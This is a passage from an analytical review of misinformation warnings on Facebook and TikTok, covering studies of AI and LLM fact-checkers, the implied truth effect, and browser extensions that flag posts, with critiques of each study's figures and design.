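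Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call the results remarkable for a viewer-level test and expect the full effect to appear among people further along the chain of sharing, which they left for later work. They are right that the control group also benefits when people who see the screen cancel a share, which hides some of the effect. But this does not explain why people who saw the screen came across 5.25% less misinformation themselves, and the team offers no explanation. Facebook's ranking software may have shown them fewer posts of a kind they had stopped sharing, or they may have had fewer shares of their own to go back and look at. Randomising whole clusters of connected friends would come closer to measuring spread, because most of a person's feed would then come from people in the same group.

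The team also does not report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error for each figure. It says only that every result is statistically significant at the 95% level.

### Habituation

The team also found that, among users who saw the screen at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, levelling off at around the fifth. Following the same people throughout was sensible, because otherwise a fall could reflect occasional sharers dropping out of the data. But everyone in this group had tried to share COVID-19 links at least ten times, so it would not include people whom the screen had permanently deterred from sharing them.

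Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take the levelling-off of the cancellation rate as evidence that the screen remains useful. That conclusion depends on how many shares people abandon without a screen, a number also missing from the main result. If the rate settled near that ordinary level, the screen no longer had any effect by the fifth viewing. Some of the early fall may also have come from people learning the controls, not from their becoming less cautious. Someone who tapped outside the screen, expecting to carry on sharing, would probably press "Continue" the next time.

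Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues cite research on warnings about computer downloads, which concluded that people keep trusting a warning only if it appears when software has detected a genuine danger and the file might still be harmless. A screen on every link that mentions COVID-19 does not meet this condition. A screen on fact-checked articles fits it better, but the team published no separate test of that screen.

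### TikTok's prompt for unverified videos

TikTok's prompt does involve a judgement on each video, namely that nobody can tell yet whether the claim is true. In *TikTok Is Adding a Potential Misinformation Warning Label*, a spokesperson told the technology site Gizmodo that the company found candidate videos through its own searches, user reports and automated detection covering text, audio and video. Moderators then sent the videos to one of three fact-checking partners, PolitiFact, Lead Stories or SciVerify.

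The automated part of the system only suggested videos for people to check. When a partner could reach no conclusion, TikTok added both a banner and the confirmation screen to the video and told the creator, who could not appeal. The video could also become ineligible for the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos.

Kristen Berman, who founded the consultancy that designed the prompt with TikTok, offered Gizmodo the hypothesis that misinformation often puts people in an emotional "hot state" in which they share on impulse, and that a pause gives them time to think. This is close to Pennycook and Rand's inattention account, but the test could not confirm it, because a prompt can also reduce sharing just by being a nuisance.

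### What the 24% compares

Each source describes the 24% fall slightly differently. Hernandez applies it to the rate at which viewers shared videos, and Axios' *TikTok will prompt users when videos are flagged as misleading* applies it to the share rate of flagged videos. The consultancy Irrational Labs reports 24% fewer shares than in a control group in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*. The control group matters because sharing of a video about breaking news would fall anyway as the news grew old. Neither company says in these announcements how many people or videos were in the test, how long it ran or how people were chosen to see the prompt. Irrational Labs offers a fuller report but says it contains only what the company is "legally allowed to" share.

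Irrational Labs describes a "pair of prompts", so the treatment was probably the banner and the screen together. If the control group saw neither, the 24% is the effect of both and cannot be credited to the extra step alone. The 7% fall in likes supports this reading. No screen interrupts a like, so the banner probably caused that fall and may also have stopped some people from tapping "share".

Reduced recommendation is harder to rule out as a cause. Hernandez describes it as an existing measure and the prompt as a further step, which suggests, though she doesn't say so directly, that TikTok was already limiting the flagged videos in both groups. If TikTok had stopped recommending only the videos with prompts, the number of shares would have fallen because fewer people saw them. The number of shares per view is less affected by this, but it could still change, since followers who look for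 a video may be more or less likely to share it than strangers who scroll to it. Twitter's results from 2020 have a similar problem. It reported 29% fewer quote tweets of misleading posts with warning labels, but it was also discouraging ordinary retweets then, a change it dropped after about two months.

No video in the test had a verdict, but some of the claims presumably turned out to be true. Once the facts were clear, TikTok could have compared how often people had cancelled shares of claims that proved true and of claims that proved false. That would have measured discernment without a survey. Neither company has published such a comparison or reported on any implied truth effect on videos without a banner.

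*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) gives some support for the size of the effect. It reports an online experiment in which people who had chosen to share disinformation then saw a prompt. After a prompt like those already in use, 77.9% still shared, so about 22% stopped. Two new kinds of prompt did better, with 66.3% still sharing after one that tried to distract them from their emotional reaction and 69.8% after one that asked them to take another perspective. But everyone in this analysis had already decided to share, so the rate could only go down, and some people would probably have changed their answer if the researchers had simply asked again.

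Publication bias is another reason to be careful with both companies' results. Green and colleagues point out that almost all experiments on the platforms take place inside the companies, and that much of this work goes unpublished. Disappointing results are the easiest to withhold, and nobody outside can check how many other prompts TikTok and Facebook tried before announcing these. The companies also prefer outcomes that they can count at scale, such as shares and clicks, and Green and colleagues cite TikTok's test as one example.

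### TikTok in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Europe, where both companies report twice a year under a voluntary code. The March 2026 reports were the first since the code gained formal status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

TikTok still runs the system in much the same form. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes machine-learning models that help detect possible misinformation, moderators who assess it using a database of earlier fact-checks, and 12 fact-checking partners in Europe. If the partners cannot verify a video, TikTok may add a banner and show users a prompt before they share it, and it stops recommending the video in the For You feed.

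Across the EU, 31.26% of users who saw the prompt in the second half of 2025 did not share the video. National rates ranged from 25.89% in Croatia to 36.23% in Spain. This is a cancellation rate, so it has the same weakness as Facebook's 45.82% and isn't comparable with the 24% from 2021. If 31% had also cancelled in the original test, a 24% fall in shares per tap on the share button would mean that about 9% of taps in the control group led to no share. That is plausible, though the two figures come from different years and countries.

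The cancellation rate has held up, at 29.93% in 2023 according to a European Commission summary of the platforms' reports. Individual users may still have become habituated to the prompt, but few can have seen it often enough to tire of it. TikTok labelled only 9,115 videos posted in the EU in those six months, about 50 a day. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimates that about 25% of the TikTok posts in its sample were false or misleading, weighted by how many people saw them. Even if TikTok deletes much of that material, the prompt reaches very little of what is left, so reducing shares of the labelled videos by 24% can have little effect on misinformation as a whole.

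TikTok's appeal figures show why a milder response than removal can be useful. In the same six months, creators in the EU lodged 62,111 appeals against removals under the misinformation policy, and TikTok reversed its decision in 45,307 cases, or 72.9%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for removals in general. If TikTok had mistakenly added a prompt to the restored videos instead of removing them, they would have lost only some of their shares, although the loss of recommendation that comes with a prompt would probably have hurt them more.

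### Facebook after January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. This removed the basis for one of Facebook's four kinds of warning, the screen for confirmed misinformation, which needs fact-checkers' verdicts to cover new claims. Screens triggered by a topic or an article's age do not need fact-checkers.

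Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) shows how much Facebook still depends on fact-checkers in the EU. Software uses signals such as user reports to put posts in a queue, and the fact-checkers choose which to review. Once they have rated a post, Facebook's software finds identical and nearly identical copies and gives them the same label. It also warns people who try to share these posts and, if fact-checkers have found the claim at least partly false, shows the posts lower in the feed. In the second half of 2025, about 120,000 fact-checking articles led to labels on more than 17 million posts, around 140 posts for each article. It is reasonable to have people judge the claims and software match the copies, because mistakes in matching are easier to avoid than mistakes about the facts.

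Facebook users in the EU abandoned between 28.7% (Romania) and 62.4% (Portugal) of their attempts to share labelled posts. The overall figure for 2023 was 37%, according to the European Commission's summary. Under the code, companies should provide baseline figures to put such rates in context. Meta gave the number of monthly Facebook users in the EU, about 263 million, which does not help. The useful baseline would be how often people abandon shares of similar unlabelled posts. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the difference between Romania and Portugal comes from the warnings, the kinds of posts that fact-checkers rated or the way people use the share button in each country.

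In the United States, Meta's Community Notes cover different claims from those that fact-checkers examine. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X, which has used Community Notes for longer. The uncorrected posts included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the American fact-checking programme, and that its system needs time to develop.

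Both sides could be right, since users may be correcting many posts that fact-checkers would not have chosen. But the number of corrections is a poor measure of how well people are protected. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, notes that Meta's 1.4 million American contributors had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half. One reason is that a note appears only if raters from both political sides agree on it. This guards against partisan corrections, but it can also leave the most divisive claims without a note. Meta reported that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but not whether they then shared less misinformation.

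Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there, but gave no timeline. The company's Oversight Board objected that notes are no substitute for fact-checking because they often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). That report came from AFP, one of Meta's fact-checking partners. In the EU, Meta had reported no change by March 2026 but said it would keep reviewing its use of fact-checks, including the possible arrival of Community Notes.

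## Fact-checks and warnings produced by AI

Facebook and TikTok leave the verdict on a doubtful claim to people, which limits how many posts can carry a warning. A large language model can give a verdict on almost any post within seconds, along with its reasons. Whether this helps depends on how readers respond when they know that a machine has judged a post, and on what they do when the verdict is wrong. (Labels saying that AI made a post are a separate measure, because they describe where the post came from and leave open whether it is true.)

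### A fact-checker with 90% recall

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. In both halves, a control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer about whether each headline was true, a third could click a button to reveal that answer, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

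To get the AI answers, the team gave ChatGPT each headline and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then sorted the answers:

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

As a detector, ChatGPT had a recall of 90%, and 18 of its 22 "false" verdicts were right (82% precision). If it had the same error rates on a feed where 1% of posts are false, only about 4% of its "false" verdicts would be right.

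ChatGPT's answers didn't help even on this balanced set. Among people who saw every answer, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group for belief and 0.4 points lower for sharing. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for belief runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so any benefit for belief was probably small. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing.

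Six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in the gap between belief in true and false headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points. These are a fifth of the true headlines, so they lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in the two false headlines that drew an "unsure" answer rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. Belief in the other 34 headlines, including the 18 false ones that ChatGPT correctly called false, did not change significantly.

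In the sharing group, a gain and a loss in discernment largely cancelled out. People became 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, which raised discernment by about 1.7 points. They also became 9.8 points more willing to share the two false headlines with "unsure" answers, which reduced it by about 1.0 point. Small changes on the other headlines offset the rest of the gain. The team did not plan this breakdown by verdict in advance, and some categories contain only two or three headlines, so the individual figures are rough.

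ChatGPT was most accurate on false headlines, but its 18 correct warnings achieved little, and the human fact-checks did not do much for false headlines either. Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points and willingness to share by 9.6. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines. Even if each confirmation had raised belief by the full 15.6 points, average belief in true headlines would have risen by 2.3 points, less than the 2.6 lost to the four wrong verdicts.

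The experiment can't show whether people respond better to fact-checks simply because a human wrote them, since the groups differed in other ways. The team recruited the human fact-check group a year after the others, at the request of reviewers. The human fact-checks opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's answers were often vague. The team also told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but not when a person had written it.

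Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer made no difference to discernment on average. About half of this group opened nearly all the answers, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. Those who opened answers were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headlines, whatever the verdict. The answers may not have caused these gaps, because people chose which ones to open. They may have checked headlines they already believed and then ignored the result. Either way, a "check this" button seems a weak safeguard, since many of its users still believed headlines that the answer had called false.

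### A newer chatbot with web search

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web and answer follow-up questions. Each reply opened with the verdict "true", "false" or "unverifiable" and cited sources, including fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbot came in two versions, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each could search only news sites of its own leaning and was instructed to reflect that ideology.

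The team ran two studies with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with the chatbot and rated it again. Half the headlines were false, and all were at most six months old. In the first study, 412 people used one version of the chatbot for four headlines and the other version for the remaining four. In the second, 293 people chose a version and used it throughout.

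Trust changed by these amounts on average:

| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. The chatbot helped overall because it was usually right. Across the two studies, the left-leaning version correctly judged about 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning version correctly judged about 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Based on the first study's figures, a chatbot that correctly judged about 85% of true headlines and 89% of false ones, and was flatly wrong about the rest,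 would widen the gap between trust in true and false headlines by about 1.3 points on the five-point scale. This estimate applies to trust, and the team did not measure sharing.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. Trust in false headlines fell by about as much whether people saw the chatbot as politically close to them or distant. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the person's own politics. In the second study, people could choose which version to use, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. He and colleagues warn that people accept verdicts from a chatbot with different politics almost as readily as from one that shares their views, which could give the few companies that run such systems a lot of influence over public debate.

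He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from DeVerna's. Their chatbot had fact-checking instructions and could search the web, whereas DeVerna's team used a general chatbot without search. Their headlines were all recent, whereas DeVerna's varied widely in age. Their participants could question a live chatbot, whereas DeVerna's saw fixed screenshots of a chatbot's answers.

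The first reason is well supported. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, found that models check claims better when they can retrieve relevant context, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3. DeVerna and colleagues themselves pointed to a "breaking news problem", where a model without search can't know about events after its training.

Better verdicts seem to be only part of the explanation, though. If the newer chatbot had given the same mix of verdicts as ChatGPT 3.5, and people had responded as they did in the two later studies, the trust gap would still have widened by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points, whereas DeVerna's participants showed no gain. The main difference is that correct "false" verdicts lowered trust in the later studies but had no significant effect on belief in DeVerna's.

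The live conversation might account for this, but an experiment on a simulated social network suggests that one message can be enough. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated how far they believed political statements, then revised their ratings after reading messages from others. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale when one of the messages came from a bot that tailored its argument to the reader, compared with 0.10 when all of them came from other participants. The bot did not reply to questions. But the researchers had told it whether each statement was true, so the experiment tested how well AI can persuade people of a correct verdict and did not measure how often AI would reach one.

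The design of the later studies may also have inflated the effect. Participants in He's study rated each headline, read a verdict and rated the same headline again, which made the researchers' aim fairly obvious. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Every participant also had to exchange at least one message with the chatbot, whereas in DeVerna's experiment about half of the people who could choose whether to see an answer rarely opened one.

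The chatbot also had an easier task than a platform's detector would. The team took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites when it could. For many headlines, it may have found the published fact-check. That is useful, but it is closer to matching a headline to an existing fact-check than to judging a new claim.

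Like the human fact-checkers, He's chatbot gave a verdict on every headline, and about half of the estimated 1.3-point gain came from confirming true ones. A hybrid system that only shows warnings loses that half and still does harm when it wrongly flags true posts. Where falsehoods are rare, most of the posts it flags could be true, and each could lose about as much trust as a confirmation would have added.

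### Wrong verdicts that people follow and right ones that they ignore

A mistaken warning can make people trust accurate content less, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. He and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found it with ordinary labels. It is one form of over-reliance, in which people accept a machine's advice when they shouldn't. A vaguer system doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Keep talking and nobody decides*, by Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues, reports an experiment with 99 people in Germany. It compared a chatbot that opened by saying whether a post contained misinformation with one that only offered to help. People classified 82% of posts correctly with the first and 76% with the second, although they sent the second more messages. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much either one helped.

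People also ignore correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements. One covers news headlines, another covers deepfake videos, and the rest cover subjects such as medical diagnosis and online reviews. When correct AI advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement, they kept their own view 80% of the time. People mostly kept their first opinion and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

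The team compared giving people AI advice with a procedure that never shows them the advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If their verdicts match, that verdict stands, and if they differ, a second person decides. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The gain depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI was right, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. When it was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and these figures imply that the procedure is more accurate than advice as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The procedure also takes more labour, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. The results come from combining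 answers that people had already given, so nobody used the procedure in the experiments themselves.

The procedure is a better way to decide which posts deserve a warning, but it doesn't affect how readers respond to the warning. People could not judge every post on a platform, but they could judge the posts that software has flagged, without seeing the software's score. That would resemble TikTok's system.

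### Who issues the warning

A warning that comes from AI might work less well than one from a person simply because people distrust machines. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested this with 2,049 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter. Each saw eight posts, four of them false, and said how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it. The control group saw no labels. In the other four groups, every false post carried a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. Compared with the control group, trust and willingness to share false posts fell by these amounts, on scales from −1 to 1:

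| Source of the warning | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.127 | 0.072 |
| Other users | 0.117 | 0.045 (not significant) |
| Platform | 0.108 | 0.070 |

AI warnings lowered trust the most, but the differences between sources were small and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Warnings from AI, fact-checkers and the platform had almost the same effect on sharing. Participants were already very reluctant to share, which left little room for any label to reduce it further.

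The gap was clearer among people who distrusted news organisations. In that group, AI warnings reduced trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers' warnings and 0.20 for other users', while the platform's own warnings had no significant effect. Among people who trusted the news media, AI did no better than the others. Some people may see a machine as politically neutral. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024), a news report, describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which warnings reduced belief and sharing even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. That fits Horne's result, since fact-checkers' labels still worked in the distrustful group, though less well than AI warnings.

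Earlier experiments were less favourable to machines. Horne cites a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and others in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced sharing most and AI warnings least, and a 2019 experiment by Seo, Xiong and Lee in which people trusted warnings from fact-checkers more than those from machines. A third found that, among liberals, there was no difference between fact-checkers, the public and algorithms. Attitudes to AI may have changed since, but these experiments also used different subjects and outcomes, so the ranking may never have been stable. All the labels in Horne's experiment were correct, whereas a real detector would often label true stories as false, and people who had just seen it do so might trust its next warning less.

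### Whether explanations help

Explaining a warning could help readers decide whether to accept it. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers added invented details to a label credited to machine learning. People became better at spotting false news but said they trusted the system less, possibly because the explanations did not fit the headlines. In a review of this literature, He and colleagues conclude that giving more detail in a fact-check, or about how a label was produced, can make warnings more effective, though they describe the role of design as small.

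The explanation on a warning label only works if people read it. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) compared four automated labels, three of which gave a reason for the warning based on the post's content, its source or how it had spread. In a pilot, people overlooked the differences between the labels when all the text was red, so the researchers printed some of it in purple. Horne found something similar with simpler labels, where about 90% of participants remembered seeing warnings but on average could recall only about 60% of the headlines that had carried one.

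Explanations may also do little to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Four datasets in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues included a total of 16 versions of AI advice with an explanation. Keeping human and AI judgements separate was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. None of the four datasets was about news, so the result may not apply to news.

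### What people infer from a missing label

Warnings also affect the posts that don't carry them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a model of a reader who updates beliefs rationally. Suppose a reader thinks that half of 100 headlines are true and that fact-checkers have examined half of them without making mistakes. The reader expects 25 false headlines to carry a warning. Of the 75 without one, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises from 50% to 67%.

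Two experiments tested this. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants saw six of the false headlines with the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had used after the 2016 election. The average rating of a false headline was 0.220 in the control group. In the warning group, it was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. Ratings of true headlines also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542. All these changes are small, but the rise for headlines without a warning, known as the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself.

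The second experiment measured willingness to share among 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content on social media. It put a much more noticeable label, a red "FALSE" stamp, on 12 of 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Willing to share | Control | "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
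| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", 38% of people said they thought unstamped headlines had passed a check. When checked true headlines were stamped too, 16% did. The model predicts this drop, because a missing stamp then means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the reader still puts the chance that it is true at 50%.

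Other experiments provide less evidence on the effect than the attention it receives would suggest. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested 2,994 people and found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change belief in headlines without tags. The experiment ran in May 2017, two months before Pennycook's first one, so it was a parallel test, although it is often read as a failed replication. It had only about 400 people in each group, too few to rule out a change of one hundredth of the scale, and Clayton and colleagues report only finding no evidence of large spillovers. They also found that a general warning about misleading articles, which needs no detector, lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

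Because of the implied truth effect, people can believe and share the false headlines a detector misses more than they would if there were no warnings. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third of false headlines carry a warning, the warnings will increase the average belief in false headlines and how widely they spread. The second experiment's sharing figures give nearly the same threshold, a recall of about 32%. At a recall of 10%, the sharing rate would be 16.1% for the tenth of false headlines with warnings and 36.2% for the rest. The average would be 34.2%, up from 29.8% with no warnings. At a recall of 90%, the average would be 18.1%.

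That threshold is probably too high for a real platform, because the team had told participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked. In the model, a reader who believes that only 10% have been checked would raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 53%. TikTok labels so few videos that most users will rarely see a warning from which to draw conclusions about other videos. The risk is greater for a system that labels enough posts to look thorough but still misses most false ones.

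The effect also has a benefit. In the second experiment it raised the sharing of unlabelled true headlines by 3.6 points, and true posts are far more common than false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps reversed this, cutting the sharing of unstamped true headlines to 35.2%, well below the control group. On a platform where most posts are unchecked, that drop would apply to nearly everything people see.

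## Browser extensions that flag posts as people read

A browser extension can change any web page that a person opens, so researchers can add warnings to a Facebook or X feed without the company's permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes extensions as one of several workarounds for the difficulty of running experiments on the platforms. One extension can contain both the detector and the nudge. But it reaches only people who install it, and it can't change what they see in a phone app.

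### On request or during scrolling

Aletheia, an extension for Google Chrome by Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), checks a claim only when the user asks. The user clicks an icon and enters the claim, and the system works through these steps:

1. GPT-4 reduces the text to one key claim and writes a Google query for it.
2. The system collects the top ten results and discards any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites.
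3. A language model decides whether each remaining result supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.
4. GPT-4 combines these judgements into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation.
5. If the evidence is insufficient or the confidence score is below 50, the system writes a new query and searches again, for up to three rounds.

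Aletheia also has a discussion area, where users comment and vote on suspect claims, and a feed of recent fact-checks. A check takes 8 to 17 seconds. Aletheia is not quite a hybrid system, because the user decides when a verdict appears. It suits people who already doubt a claim, but someone about to share a false story on impulse is unlikely to open it.

FakeZero (Essahli, Sarsar and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that checks Facebook and X posts as they scroll into view. A small classifier on the user's own computer estimates how likely each post is to be misinformation, without sending any text elsewhere. If the score is high enough, a red banner appears under the post with the words "Warning: This content may contain false information." The smaller version of the classifier takes about 40 milliseconds per post and was right 96.1% of the time in tests, while the larger takes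 about 103 milliseconds and was right 97.4% of the time.

FakeZero is fast, but it classifies a post by its wording alone, because it replaces links and usernames with placeholders and does not search for evidence. It therefore has little basis for distinguishing a true report from a false one written in similar language. Aletheia searches for evidence but takes at least 75 times as long.

### What the scores mean on a real feed

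Sallami and Aïmeur tested Aletheia on two existing datasets and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On 744 news items from PolitiFact, 345 of them false, it scored 0.83 for false items and 0.85 for true ones. On LIAR, a set of 12,807 short political claims, it scored 0.83 and 0.87. Aletheia beat all eleven rival systems on both datasets.

Like the GPT-5.1 chatbot, Aletheia may owe some of this success to published fact-checks. The system filters out unreliable sites but not fact-checking sites, so a search for a PolitiFact item could return PolitiFact's own verdict. Without the search step, the F1 scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, little better than guessing.

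The LIAR figures are also inconsistent. A recall of 87% on the 3,555 false claims means that the system missed about 460 of them, but its reported precision of 83% on the claims it labelled true implies that it missed about 1,650. The PolitiFact figures are roughly consistent, so they are the safer guide.

Essahli and colleagues pooled five English-language datasets, removed near-duplicates, and trained and tested FakeZero on the remaining items, about 226,000 in all. About 64% of the items were misinformation, so flagging every item would have been right almost two times in three. In the final test, the larger version missed 760 of roughly 39,100 false items and wrongly flagged 1,068 of roughly 21,400 true ones.

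These error rates allow a rough estimate of how each detector would do on a feed where 1% of posts are false:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of posts are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeZero, larger version | 98% | 5% | 97% | about 17% |
| Aletheia with GPT-4 | 83% | 14% | 84% | about 6% |
| Aletheia with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 1% | 98% | about 37% |

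Someone who scrolled past 500 posts with FakeZero running would see about 5 banners on false posts and 25 on true ones. With that many false alarms, many people would probably learn to ignore the banner.

Sallami and Aïmeur treat the GPT-3.5 version as inferior because it missed many false items. But it would do less damage than the more balanced GPT-4 version on a feed where falsehoods are rare. The GPT-4 version's errors matter less in an extension that people consult on purpose, because they will mostly enter claims they already doubt. If half of those claims were false, about 86% of the GPT-4 version's "fake" verdicts would be right.

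FakeZero's accuracy score also can't show that people would share less misinformation, because Essahli and colleagues tested it without any users. Even when the detector flags a false post, a reader has to notice the banner, believe it and decide not to share a post they would otherwise have shared. Suppose a banner cut the sharing of flagged posts by 24%, the figure from TikTok's test. A detector with 98% recall would then cut false shares by 23.5%, and one with 80% recall by 19%. If the banner instead cut the sharing of flagged posts by 48%, even the weaker detector would cut false shares by 38%. The reader's response therefore matters more than the last few points of accuracy.

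### Signals other than falsehood

Some extensions flag faulty reasoning instead of judging whether a post is true. Iffy-Or-Not (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) uses a language model to highlight fallacies in online comments. It looks for personal attacks, appeals to emotion, popularity or false authority, and claims that one thing caused another merely because they occur together. Beside each highlight, it offers suggested web searches, questions to consider and a space for discussion. A comment can contain a fallacy and still be true, but 3 of the 18 people who tried the tool said they had treated fallacious content as false.

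The tool reported its accuracy to users as 84%. That is how often the model named the right fallacy in the 519 test examples where it had found one. The fallacies came from student quiz websites, where they are probably easier to spot than in a real argument. The only texts without fallacies were 99 statements of scientific fact, and the model seems to have wrongly flagged about four of them. The test therefore can't show how often the tool would highlight a sound comment on a discussion forum.

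An earlier extension for Twitter, NudgeCred, used even simpler signals. Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues (2021), in *NudgeCred*, sorted news tweets into three groups:

- "reliable" tweets came from 25 mainstream outlets and had a green background
- "questionable" tweets came from the same outlets but had at least one reply containing a question mark, and had a yellow background
- "unreliable" tweets came from a list of 397 dubious sites, and the extension faded them so that they were harder to read

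A reply asking "When did this happen?" was enough to turn a tweet yellow. One user pointed out that this could penalise outlets with varied audiences. The New York Times might draw more sceptical replies than Fox News because more of its readers disagree with it.

In one experiment, 430 Americans rated the credibility of nine tweets on a scale from 0 to 1, and about half of them saw the markings. The markings raised the average rating for "reliable" tweets from 0.62 to 0.67 and lowered it from 0.58 to 0.55 for "questionable" tweets and from 0.46 to 0.37 for "unreliable" ones. The gap between reliable and unreliable tweets grew from 0.16 to 0.30. But the categories were based on sources and replies, not on whether each tweet was true, so people's ratings may only have moved closer to the researchers' list.

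An earlier prototype had no green marking, and it backfired. People who saw tweets marked in yellow rated them as slightly more credible (0.71) than did people who saw the same kind of tweet unmarked (0.67). Bhuiyan and colleagues suspected that readers lacked a clear scale, so they added green. How readers interpret a warning seems to depend on the other labels in the feed, as with the "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps in the implied truth experiments.

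### What the user studies measured

In Aletheia's user study, 250 people watched a video explaining the tool and then rated it. All three main features scored about 4 out of 5, and overall usability scored 83.4 out of 100, which counts as good. The study had no control group and did not measure belief or sharing. Participants agreed that the feed of fact-checks encouraged them to check news more often, but the study did not record whether they did.

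The participants weren't typical social media users. Some belonged to the researchers' own group, and the rest came through two survey websites. About 88% were under 35, and 43% worked in science, research or technology.

Even so, this was a large study for the field. Sallami and Aïmeur list eleven earlier extensions, only two of which had user studies, with 27 and 16 people.

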